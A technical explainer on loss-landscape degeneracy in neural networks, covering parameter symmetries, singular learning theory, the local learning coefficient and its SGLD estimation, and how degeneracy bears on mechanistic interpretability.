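# Loss-landscape degeneracy as a tool for mechanistic interpretability

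## Why many parameter settings give the same network

A neural network's loss landscape is degenerate when many different settings of its parameters give the same performance, or nearly the same. The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large language model has billions of them. Degeneracy complicates mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by examining its internals, because very different parameter values can implement the same algorithm. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proposed studying degeneracy systematically, by removing it where possible and using its pattern to find the structure that performs the network's computation.

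### Parameters, loss and curvature

A neural network is a function f(x, θ) that uses parameters θ to turn an input x, such as a piece of text, into a prediction, one layer at a time. A typical layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of parameters (the weights), adds further parameters (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each coordinate. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each coordinate of the result is a neuron, and the numbers a layer produces on a given input are its activations. Activations change with the input, but the parameters are fixed after training.

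Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss as the sum or average, over a data set, of a function that compares the network's prediction on each example with the correct answer. With the data held fixed, the loss depends only on the parameters, and the loss landscape is this function pictured as a surface with one horizontal dimension for each parameter. The gradient, the vector of the loss's first derivatives, points uphill, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. For a function with several outputs, the first derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, whose entries measure how much each output changes when each input changes slightly.

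At the bottom of a valley the gradient is zero, so the local shape depends on second derivatives. The Hessian H is the matrix that collects them. Close to a minimum θ₀,

L(θ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀),

plus terms of third order and above. The eigenvectors of H are directions in parameter space, and the eigenvalue belonging to each one measures how steeply the loss curves along it.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two parameters. Let u and v be changes to the parameters, and suppose the loss rises by (u + v)². All four entries of the Hessian are then 2, and its eigenvalues are 4 and 0. The eigenvalue 4 is for the direction in which u and v increase equally. The eigenvalue 0 is for the direction in which v falls by as much as u rises, so the changes cancel and the loss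 stays the same. This second direction is a free direction, meaning that the parameters can move along it without raising the loss. Degeneracy is the existence of many parameter settings with the same, or nearly the same, loss or outputs, and free directions are its local form.

Every free direction gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a zero eigenvalue does not always mean the direction is free. For example, a loss that grows as u⁴ has zero second derivative at u = 0, yet it rises as u moves away from 0.

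The Fisher information matrix is closely related to the Hessian for networks that output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the Fisher matrix measures how strongly a small step in each parameter direction changes those probabilities. Ji and colleagues define it through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. They average the divergence from the trained model's predictions to those of a slightly altered model over inputs. The Fisher matrix is the Hessian of this average at the trained parameters, so computing it requires no correct answers. *Under the Influence* (2026) makes the same point in terms of the loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss on probabilities, the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, a common substitute for the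 Hessian, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. A practical benefit of the Fisher matrix is that it never has negative eigenvalues, whereas the Hessian of a real network's loss often does.

### The parts researchers look for

A feature is a variable that the network represents in its activations, such as the language of a text or the depth of nested brackets at some point in a line of code. It often corresponds to a direction in activation space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, also require a feature to be causally relevant to the model's behaviour. Separating representation from causal relevance is useful because a network can represent information it never uses. A feature is computationally relevant if changing it changes the output.

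A mechanism is a part of the network's learned algorithm that does one job and is active on only some inputs. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out one behaviour. The components are often attention heads, the units of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that move information between positions in the text. Barez and colleagues give the example of two attention heads that together pick up a pattern from the prompt.

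To test a claim about what part of a network does, researchers remove or replace that part and see how the output changes. This is called ablation. The simplest version sets a component's output to zero. The result can mislead because a second component may compensate for the missing one, in which case removing either alone has little effect on the network's output.

In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features must then share neurons, which would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because such neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

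### Two changes that alter nothing

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 2 and its output weights by ½ does not change the network's output on any input. If the weighted sum arriving at the neuron was 1.5 and the output weight was 4, the neuron contributed 6 to the next layer. After the change, the sum is 3, the output weight is 2, and the contribution is still 6. If the sum was −1.5, it becomes −3, and ReLU returns zero in both cases.

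The factor of 2 can be replaced by any α > 0. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the general rule, ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), which lets one shift the scale of a hidden neuron between its incoming and outgoing weights. The equivalent settings lie along a curve. With a single input weight w, no bias, and a single output weight v, all settings with the same product wv are equivalent. Starting from w = v = 1, the free direction raises w and lowers v by equal amounts, but a straight step of size t changes the product to (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², so the path has to bend to keep the product at 1. The squared error along the straight line grows only as t⁴, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at w = v = 1.

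The attention head is a second example. A head multiplies the vector at each text position by a value matrix W_V, which produces a shorter vector. It then takes weighted averages of these shorter vectors across positions and multiplies each average by an output matrix W_O to return it to full width. Averaging is linear, so it can be done before or after the matrix multiplications, and the two matrices affect the output only through their product W_O W_V. Replacing W_V by S⁻¹W_V and W_O by W_O S, for any invertible matrix S, leaves the output unchanged because S cancels in the product. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) sets out this symmetry in full.

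Doubling one matrix and halving the other is the simplest case, but S can also rotate or shear the short vectors. This allows much more freedom than a ReLU neuron has. With short vectors of length 64, S has 4,096 entries, each of which can vary. An individual entry of W_V has no meaning by itself because it depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Here, researchers can easily avoid the problem by studying the product of the two matrices.

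Both freedoms follow from the architecture, so they can be identified before training, as can several others catalogued in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025). Bushnaq and colleagues were looking for freedom that depends on what a particular network has learned. Singular learning theory, the statistical theory of models whose parameters the data do not uniquely determine, gave them reason to expect plenty of it. *Patterning* (2026) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix has only positive eigenvalues, and as singular otherwise. Deep networks are singular. The theory's main quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how degenerate a solution is, and the theory predicts that learning favours more degenerate solutions.

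### Equal loss, equal outputs, equal functions

Two parameter settings can be "the same" in a weak or a strong sense, and methods based on degeneracy do not all use the same sense.

Equal loss is the weakest sense in which two parameter settings can give the same network. Two classifiers that each fail on a tenth of the examples, with equal confidence, have the same loss even if they fail on different examples. Zhao and colleagues describe a cleaner case, a network whose loss depends only on the inner products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together preserves every inner product, so the loss stays the same even though the outputs change.

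Requiring equal outputs on the training data is stricter than requiring equal training loss. For example, a network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might be trained on data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Its outputs there depend only on the sum w₁ + w₂, so the settings (1, 1) and (2, 0) agree on every training example. This is the (u + v)² landscape again, up to a constant. On the new input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, however, the first setting returns 1 and the second returns 2. Two settings give the same function only if their outputs are equal on every input. This is the strictest standard, and the ReLU and attention examples meet it. Equal outputs on every input imply equal outputs on the training data, which imply equal training loss, but neither converse holds.

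Standard singular learning theory compares parameter settings by their loss. Bushnaq and colleagues objected that this treats too many settings as equivalent, because different algorithms can have the same average loss. They replaced the loss with the behavioural loss, the average squared difference between a changed network's outputs and the original network's outputs on the training data. Ji and colleagues do much the same with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, on the inputs of a single task. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which splits a network's parameters into parts, looks for directions that can be removed on some inputs but matter on others, so a direction that is free in this sense may still be essential to the network as a whole.

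None of these methods checks every possible input, so a parameter that looks free may matter on untested data. Bushnaq and colleagues offer a partial answer based on weight decay, a penalty on large weights that training usually includes. In the example above, the penalty is lower at (1, 1), where the sum of squares is 2, than at (2, 0), where it is 4. A network at (1, 1) responds to x₁ + x₂ and ignores the difference between them, which is sensible because that difference didn't vary in the training data. But training only tends towards such solutions, so there is no guarantee about any particular network.

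Two parameter settings that compute the same function can still learn differently. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes two recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) with different connections but identical internal activity and outputs. Adding noise to the inputs did not distinguish them, but further training on a new task did, because the same training rule changed their parameters differently.

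### An obstacle and a source of evidence

Interpretability researchers care about this degeneracy for two reasons. The more obvious is that free parameters can distort measurements of a network. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives an example from the other half of the attention head, the query and key matrices that determine how much attention each position pays to the others. Scaling one matrix up and the other down by the same factor leaves the head's behavior unchanged, but the gradients with respect to the two matrices scale in opposite directions. A researcher who ranks heads by the size of their gradients can therefore get a different ranking even though the network computes the same function.

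In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) review evidence that neurons, attention heads and layers are not the natural units of a network's computation. Sparse dictionary learning, the most popular alternative when they wrote, searches the activations for feature directions. They object that activations are what the mechanisms act on, while the mechanisms themselves lie in the parameters and nonlinear functions. Anyone who studies the parameters instead has to deal with degeneracy, because many parameter settings give the same network. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest describing the network in a form that stays the same when the parameters change in ways that don't affect what it computes, hoping that this description will be easier to interpret.

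The other reason is that the pattern of free and constrained directions may itself be informative. If a ReLU neuron's output weights are all zero, its input weights can take any values without affecting the network's output. If the network relies on the neuron, the input weights lose nearly all of that freedom, so someone who knew only which parameters were free could tell the two cases apart. More generally, Ji and colleagues expect that a component that carries more of a computation should matter more under ablation and be more tightly constrained, because more of the output depends on its parameters.

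Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Bushnaq and most of his co-authors worked, argued more broadly in its summary of the project that because training lowers the loss, the loss landscape must determine which features a network learns, so its structure should help identify them. This seems a good reason to study the landscape, but the claim seems somewhat too strong. The starting point and training procedure also influence which parameter setting a network reaches, and settings with exactly equal loss have the same height in the landscape, so height cannot determine which of them training reaches.

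A researcher can also know that a component is constrained without knowing what it does. Ji and colleagues concede that geometry alone cannot identify which computation a geometric change reflects. Identifying it still requires ablations or something similar. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues counted singular learning theory among the theories that had either not produced objects easy to use for interpretability or not been successfully connected to the field's methods.

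In their 2024 proposal, an early attempt to make that connection, Bushnaq and colleagues identified three structures in a network that leave parameters free: linear dependence among a layer's activations, linear dependence among the gradients passed back to it, and synchronised ReLU neurons, which fire on the same inputs. They then constructed the interaction basis, a new set of coordinates for the activations that was meant to be unaffected by this freedom. *Dead Directions* (2026) observes that the construction removes the two linear dependences but leaves the synchronised neurons in place.

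## Measuring how many parameter settings share a loss

The simplest way to measure a network's degeneracy is to count its free directions, along which the parameters can move without changing the loss. But this count is inaccurate when the parameters can move along either of two directions but not both at once, or when the loss rises very slowly along a direction. Singular learning theory instead measures the volume of parameter space where the loss is within a small tolerance of its minimum, and how quickly that volume shrinks as the tolerance falls.

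### Volume and its exponent

Let V(ε) be the volume of the region of parameter space where the loss is less than ε above its minimum. For a single parameter with loss w², the region is the interval from −√ε to √ε, so V(ε) = 2√ε. For two parameters with loss w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of radius √ε, so V(ε) = πε. Dividing ε by 100 makes the interval 10 times shorter but the disc's area 100 times smaller, because the second loss constrains two parameters.

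The learning coefficient λ is the exponent in this relationship. If V(ε) ≈ cε^λ for small ε, then λ is ½ for the interval and 1 for the disc. In general,

λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε · d log V(ε)/dε,

which is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε as ε goes to zero. A lower coefficient means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so more settings have nearly minimal loss and the minimum is more degenerate.

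Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, defined the coefficient for the whole parameter space. A network's parameter space contains many different solutions, however, and researchers usually want to study the one that training found. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, restricted the volume to a small ball around one minimum, chosen so that no setting inside it has a lower loss. The exponent of this restricted volume is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. The full law for small ε is

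V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. The logarithmic factor disappears when m = 1, as it does for the interval and the disc.

The LLC can also be read as an amount of information. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by about 2^λ, so specifying the smaller region takes about λ more bits.

Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Such a change scales each small volume by a factor between two fixed positive limits, which can alter c but not the exponent. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's input and output weights therefore does not change the LLC, although it does change the curvature that the Hessian measures.

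### From the exponent to a parameter count

Suppose a network has N parameters, and N_free of them can vary without affecting the loss. Each of the other k = N − N_free parameters adds a quadratic term aᵢuᵢ², where uᵢ is its distance from the minimum. The loss is below ε inside a k-dimensional ellipsoid whose half-width along the i-th axis is √(ε/aᵢ). The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the product of these k half-widths, and so to ε^(k/2). The free parameters only multiply this by a constant, the size of the neighbourhood in which they vary. Therefore

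λ = (N − N_free)/2,

and 2λ is the number of parameters that affect the loss. The steepnesses aᵢ change c but not λ. For the loss (u + v)², for example, the low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ and 2λ = 1, even though there are two parameters.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived a similar count for a small nonlinear network with K hidden neurons. Each neuron squares its weighted input and has d input weights and p output weights. As with a ReLU neuron, rescaling leaves one direction per neuron free, so the coefficient is K(d + p − 1)/2 if the neurons' weights have no special relationships and there are few enough neurons that their contributions don't overlap.

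In the quadratic case, the Hessian has k nonzero eigenvalues, so λ is half its rank. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this equality holds only where the loss is locally a sum of squares. For the loss w⁴, half the rank is 0, but the loss is below ε for w between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼ and w counts as half a parameter.

The problem is worse when free directions interact. One example is a neuron with one input weight w₁, one output weight w₂, no bias, and positive inputs. Its output is proportional to w₁w₂, so if the correct output is always zero, its average squared error is, up to a constant factor, L = w₁²w₂². The loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the minimum-loss settings form a cross made of the two axes. At the centre of the cross, either weight can change alone without raising the loss, and all the second derivatives are zero, so the Hessian has rank 0. Changing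 both weights together does raise the loss, even though counting free axes or zero eigenvalues would suggest that neither weight matters.

To find the exponent, consider the square in which both weights lie between −1 and 1. The loss is below ε where |w₁w₂| < √ε. If |w₁| is less than √ε, then w₂ can take any value in the square. Otherwise w₂ must lie within √ε/|w₁| of zero. Adding up these ranges over all values of w₁ gives

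V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

So λ = ½ and m = 2, and the two weights together count as one parameter. On an arm of the cross away from the centre, λ is also ½, but m = 1. For the more general loss w₁^(2k)w₂^(2k), *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) gives a coefficient of 1/(2k) everywhere on the cross and a multiplicity of 2 at the centre and 1 elsewhere. The crossing therefore shows up only in the logarithmic factor, whose effect on the slope of log V(ε) against log ε fades slowly as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.000001, the slope for the simple cross is still 0.44 rather than ½.

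### Why learning might favour low coefficients

Singular learning theory's claim that learning favours degenerate solutions comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior φ(θ), a probability distribution over parameter settings θ. After n examples, it updates the prior to a posterior, which weights each setting in proportion to exp(−nLₙ(θ)) φ(θ), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. The learner's confidence in a solution θ₀ depends on the total posterior weight of the settings around it.

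This total has a common factor of exp(−nLₙ(θ₀)). What remains is an integral of exp(−n × excess loss), where the excess loss is the amount by which a setting's loss exceeds that of θ₀. The integrand is close to 1 where the excess is well below 1/n and close to 0 where it is well above 1/n. The integral is therefore roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) when m = 1. Taking the negative logarithm of the total gives the free energy,

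F ≈ nLₙ(θ₀) + λ log n,

plus smaller terms. A lower free energy means a larger share of the posterior. For two solutions A and B, the logarithm of the odds in favour of A is approximately

n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n.

If the losses are equal, only the coefficients matter at this order. With n = 1,000,000 examples and coefficients that differ by 1, the odds favour the more degenerate solution by about a million to one. But a small difference in loss can cancel this advantage, since n grows much faster than log n. In the same example, an average loss lower by 0.000014 would offset a coefficient higher by 1.

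A low local learning coefficient (LLC) doesn't necessarily mean a simple algorithm. Lau and colleagues show this with a contrived model whose single parameter w blends two functions, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ returns its input unchanged and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model implements the lookup table, its output changes very slowly with w, and the LLC is 1/16. Near w = 1, where it implements the much simpler f₁, the LLC is ½. The LLC measures how precisely this model's parameters must be set to implement a function. Lau and colleagues suspect that it tracks simplicity more closely in real networks, whose parameters act more like a program than a knob that blends two functions, but they have not shown this.

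### Does gradient descent have the same preference?

Networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) rather than Bayesian updating. SGD follows the gradient of the loss on small random batches of examples and ends at a single parameter setting. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, states that the theory holds exactly for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to SGD. It also cites work that derives SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule.

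Larsson studied a process that lies between the two, in which the parameters follow the gradient while random noise pushes them equally strongly in every direction. When the learning rate is very small, the parameters stay close to the zero-loss set and drift along it. On the cross, if w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is close to zero, the loss slopes down towards smaller w₁ whenever noise moves w₂ away from zero. The parameters therefore tend to drift towards the centre, and Larsson's calculation suggests that they stop there. More generally, he derived a candidate for the limiting motion in which the parameters move through progressively more degenerate parts of the zero-loss set.

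The argument doesn't yet cover ordinary training. SGD's noise comes from the choice of batch, so it is usually stronger in some directions than others. Larsson's method also requires the loss to be analytic (equal to its Taylor series near each point), which excludes ReLU networks in general. He also has not proved that the process converges to the candidate.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, modelled the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, with the loss landscape restricting where the parameters can go. They concluded that, under reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered Bayesian posterior, which gives the loss a different weight and is adjusted for which regions are accessible. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes the related hypothesis that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises the average loss minus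 a temperature times the entropy of the weights (a measure of how widely they spread), and that the temperature rises with the learning rate.

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR10 data set while varying one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimated local learning coefficients (LLCs) and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached almost zero training loss, so that loss alone could not have distinguished them. The experiment doesn't show whether the lower LLC caused the better accuracy, because these settings also change other things about training.

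In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet tested the preference more directly by trying to change which of two algorithms a network learned for classifying sequences of brackets. One algorithm checked whether the brackets were correctly nested, and the other only compared the numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both classified every training example correctly. Wang and Murfet estimated which sequences would raise each algorithm's LLC, added similar sequences to the training data, and trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

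All 100 models learned to count when the training data included added sequences that raised the LLC of the nesting algorithm. A second data set included added sequences meant to raise the LLC of the counting algorithm. With this data, mean accuracy on test sequences that only the nesting algorithm classified correctly rose from 0.310 to 0.497. However, the LLC of the counting algorithm had fallen slightly on the second data set, contrary to the prediction, while that of the nesting algorithm had fallen much more. The gap between them still moved in the intended direction, so the shift in what the models learned is consistent with a preference for low LLCs. This evidence is not conclusive, because extra training examples change the gradients throughout training, which could favour one algorithm for reasons unrelated to its final LLC.

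Even if SGD has this preference, the theory does not predict when it will affect a particular training run. Cullen and colleagues describe grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and then, much later, suddenly begins to generalise, as a move from a memorising solution with a higher LLC to a generalising one with a lower LLC. In their account, the LLCs determine which solution has the higher posterior probability, but the optimiser determines when the network moves. In their experiments with modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), the estimated LLC tracked the start of generalisation.

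This uncertainty does not affect the LLC's use as a description of a trained network. The difficulty there is that equal loss is not quite what an interpretability researcher wants to measure.

### Same behaviour, within a tolerance

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to count the ways in which a network's parameters can change while the network continues to implement the same function. They identified three obstacles to using the ordinary LLC for this:

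- Different functions can have the same average loss, so the LLC may count a change of function as freedom.
- The LLC is defined only at a minimum, but researchers often study networks whose training stopped before reaching one.
- Taking ε to zero counts only exact equivalence, so two functions that differ by a trace of noise count as different.

The behavioural loss deals with different functions and unfinished training together. Written out, it is

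L_B(θ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀)‖²,

where θ₀ now stands for the original network's parameters, whether or not they are a minimum of the training loss, and the sum runs over the n training inputs. Two settings with zero behavioural loss give the same outputs on all of these inputs. The original network also has zero behavioural loss by definition, and the loss can't be negative, so every network is at a global minimum of its own behavioural loss, however poorly it was trained. For language models, they suggest replacing the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions.

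They infer that the behavioural LLC can't be lower than the ordinary one, because equal behaviour is a stricter requirement than equal loss. The requirement is stricter, but the LLC also depends on how fast each loss rises near its minimum. Suppose a model always outputs w² when the correct answer is −1. Its training loss is lowest at w = 0 and rises above that minimum by 2w² + w⁴, giving an LLC of ½. Its behavioural loss is w⁴, giving a lower LLC of ¼. The inequality therefore needs further conditions. For example, when a network fits its training data perfectly under squared error, the two losses are identical and so are the LLCs.

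Bushnaq and colleagues dealt with exact equivalence by not taking the limit. They think of a trained network as an algorithm plus some noise that an interpretation can ignore. Their example is a transformer trained on modular addition, which can contain parts that make its loss worse, so that removing them improves it. They therefore measured the exponent at a chosen loss cutoff ε:

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε)/dε.

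The effective parameter count is twice this quantity for the behavioural loss, N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε). "Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability" conjectures that a description of the network with no arbitrary choices of parameters, accurate up to noise of size ε, would need N_eff(ε) parameters.

They illustrate the effect of the cutoff with the loss L = c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. Very close to zero, the quadratic term dominates and the exponent should be ½. Further out, the quartic term dominates and it should be ¼. Setting the loss equal to ε and solving for w gives the edge of the low-loss interval, and differentiating its logarithm gives

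λ(ε) = ¼ (1 + c²/√(c⁴ + 4ε)).

For c = 0.1 the values are:

| Loss cutoff ε | Exponent λ(ε) | Effective parameter count 2λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.99 |

The same parameter thus counts as about half a parameter at the loosest cutoff and almost a whole one at the tightest. The change happens around ε = c⁴, which is 0.0001 here. The 2024 paper puts the crossover at c^(1/4), or about 0.56. This is apparently an error, because the exponent is still close to ¼ at a cutoff of 0.01, far below 0.56.

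Bushnaq and colleagues describe the choice of cutoff as an open problem and suggest that it should depend on the question. For instance, if a researcher trains several networks on the same task from different random starting points, the cutoff might be about as large as the variation between the networks. The choice matters because an effective parameter count has no single value without a cutoff.

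Using a finite cutoff also loses some of the LLC's independence from coordinates. Stretching the axes by constant factors multiplies V(ε) by a constant and leaves the slope unchanged, as long as the neighbourhood stretches with them. But a nonlinear change of coordinates can distort the low-loss region by different amounts at different distances from the minimum, which changes λ(ε). This seems a reasonable tradeoff for ignoring noise, but it means an effective parameter count is only approximately a property of the function the network computes.

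*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measures the local volume itself at a finite cutoff, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the training loss. The method gets a reasonable estimate from a small number of samples. Its disadvantage is that rescaling the parameters can change the volume, though not its limiting exponent.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

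Researchers can't calculate V(ε) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau and colleagues instead estimate the exponent by making small random changes to the trained network's parameters and measuring how much the loss rises on average. The procedure has four steps.

1. Define a distribution over parameter settings near the trained network, with density proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²). The first term favours settings with low loss. The second pulls them towards θ₀, and γ controls the strength of the pull. This is the localised, tempered posterior, and β, the inverse temperature, is set to 1/log n.
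2. Draw settings from this distribution with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting from θ₀, each step moves the parameters by η/2 times the sum of two terms: −nβ times the gradient of the loss on a small batch, and γ(θ₀ − θ). It then adds random noise with variance η to every parameter.
3. Discard the early draws, before the loss has levelled off, and average the loss over the rest.
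4. Subtract the loss of the trained network and multiply by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ (average Lₙ(θ) − Lₙ(θ₀)).

Scaling by nβ turns an average rise in loss into a count of constrained directions. If the loss rises as au² in some direction and the pull is negligible, the draws follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2nβa). The average of au² is then 1/(2nβ) for any a, because the draws spread less in steep directions and more in shallow ones. Each such direction therefore adds ½ to λ̂, and a free direction adds nothing. By the same calculation, a direction in which the loss rises as u⁴ adds ¼. These values match the exponents from the volume definition.

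With the pull included, a quadratic direction contributes about ½ only if 2nβa is much larger than γ. Much shallower directions contribute almost nothing, so γ acts as a cutoff on steepness. The temperature also sets a loss scale, because the average excess loss in the formula is λ̂ log n/n. With a million examples and an estimate of 100, this is about 0.0014. In practice, the estimator therefore measures degeneracy at a finite scale, although the LLC is defined by a limit.

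Lau and colleagues sometimes got negative estimates because the sampler had moved into a region with lower loss than the trained network. Replacing the training loss with the behavioural loss would prevent this common failure, because the behavioural loss has its minimum at the trained network.

The most important setting is the step size η. If it is too small, the draws don't spread out far enough in the time available and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or infinite. Lau and colleagues recommend monitoring the acceptance probability, a standard check on the numerical error of each step, and aiming for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. Their appendix advises a larger step when the probability is too low, which appears to be a mistake, because larger steps cause more error. They recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, because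 a very strong pull makes the draws insensitive to the loss. A weak pull can let them travel too far from the network under study. In their main experiments they discarded the first 90% of each run.

### Checks against known values

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks because Miki Aoyagi had already published an exact formula for their learning coefficients. These networks multiply the input by a series of weight matrices with no nonlinear function in between. Such a network can only compute what a single matrix could, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so its loss landscape is highly degenerate.

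Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about a thousand parameters to about 100 million. They used 10,000 sampling steps for the smaller networks and 50,000 for the larger ones, and reduced the step size as the networks grew. The estimates were close to the theoretical values at all six sizes, including when SGD had to find the minimum first. The comparison is inexact because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them. Lau and colleagues expected the two to differ little but had not proved it.

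In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a benchmark from deep linear networks, in which the same network has solutions with different, known degeneracies. They compared five samplers on models of up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a version of SGLD that adjusts each parameter's step size according to the recent size of its gradients.

They also note that these results are surprising, because existing proofs that SGLD samples correctly assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly far from the minimum. For a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows too fast for the proofs to apply. Related samplers are known to diverge in such landscapes. The local estimates work anyway, and no theory yet explains why.

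The justification for the estimator also has a gap. Watanabe proved that the estimate becomes correct on average as the number of examples grows, but his theorem assumes draws from a strictly bounded neighbourhood. The Gaussian pull is a softer restriction, and Lau and colleagues conjecture that it leads to the same coefficient for suitable values of γ.

An estimator that is accurate on linear networks may be inaccurate on nonlinear ones, where there are few exact values to compare with. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives upper bounds on the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer and certain smooth activation functions. Comparing an estimate with these bounds could show that it is much too high, but not that it is too low.

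*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) shows how much the result can depend on tuning. After a search over 25 combinations of settings, the estimate for a small network with squared-ReLU neurons was 116.7 ± 2.2. The same settings gave 157 ± 57 for a network with a different activation function. For a single dead unit, the estimates were negative, and no choice of settings corrected them. Lau and colleagues treat estimates for real networks as useful mainly for comparison, and in their ResNet18 experiments they held the sampler's settings fixed to keep the numbers comparable. For networks as different as the two in *Measuring Dead Directions*, fixed settings can make the comparison unreliable, while tuning each network separately could create differences unrelated to degeneracy.

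## Structures inside a network that leave parameters free

A learning coefficient measures how degenerate a trained network is but doesn't identify which parts cause the degeneracy. Bushnaq and colleagues traced some of it to the linear dependences and synchronised neurons introduced earlier. They studied fully connected networks, where each neuron receives every activation from the previous layer, and presented these sources as a starting point rather than a complete list.

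### How a weight affects the output

A weight matrix W connects the d neurons of one layer, with activations h₁(x), …, h_d(x), to the d′ neurons of the next. The preactivation of neuron i in the later layer is the weighted sum pᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ hⱼ(x). To include the biases, Bushnaq and colleagues add an activation that always equals 1 and treat each bias as the weight on it.

The Hessian of the behavioural loss is easy to calculate at the original parameters. Because the outputs there are the original ones, the terms containing second derivatives of the outputs vanish, leaving

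H_ab = (2/n) Σₓ Σₖ (∂fₖ/∂θ_a)(∂fₖ/∂θ_b),

where k runs over the outputs. This is a Gram matrix, which means that each entry is the inner product of two vectors. Here, each parameter's vector lists its effects on every output for every training input. It follows that for any step v in parameter space,

vᵀHv = (2/n) Σₓ Σₖ (first-order change in fₖ(x) along v)².

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so the Hessian is flat along v exactly when a step along v has no first-order effect on any output for any training input. The argument is much the same if the Kullback–Leibler divergence replaces the squared difference, except that the outputs are weighted differently.

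Each derivative is also a product of two factors. The weight Wᵢⱼ affects the output only through pᵢ, and raising the weight by a small amount raises pᵢ by hⱼ times as much. The chain rule then gives

∂fₖ/∂Wᵢⱼ = (∂fₖ/∂pᵢ) · hⱼ(x).

The derivative of the output with respect to the weight from activation hⱼ to preactivation pᵢ is the output's derivative with respect to pᵢ, multiplied by hⱼ. If the output rises by 3 for each unit of pᵢ, and hⱼ is 2, the derivative with respect to the weight is 6. The output's derivative with respect to pᵢ is an entry of the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the preactivations. Linear dependence among either these Jacobian entries or the activations makes some combinations of weight changes cancel.

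### Activations that lie in a subspace

Suppose three activations in a layer satisfy h₃ = h₁ + 2h₂ on every training input. A neuron in the next layer can then add t to its weight on h₁, add 2t to its weight on h₂ and subtract t from its weight on h₃ without changing its preactivation. If the next layer has five neurons, each can use a different value of t, so this one dependence leaves five parameters free.

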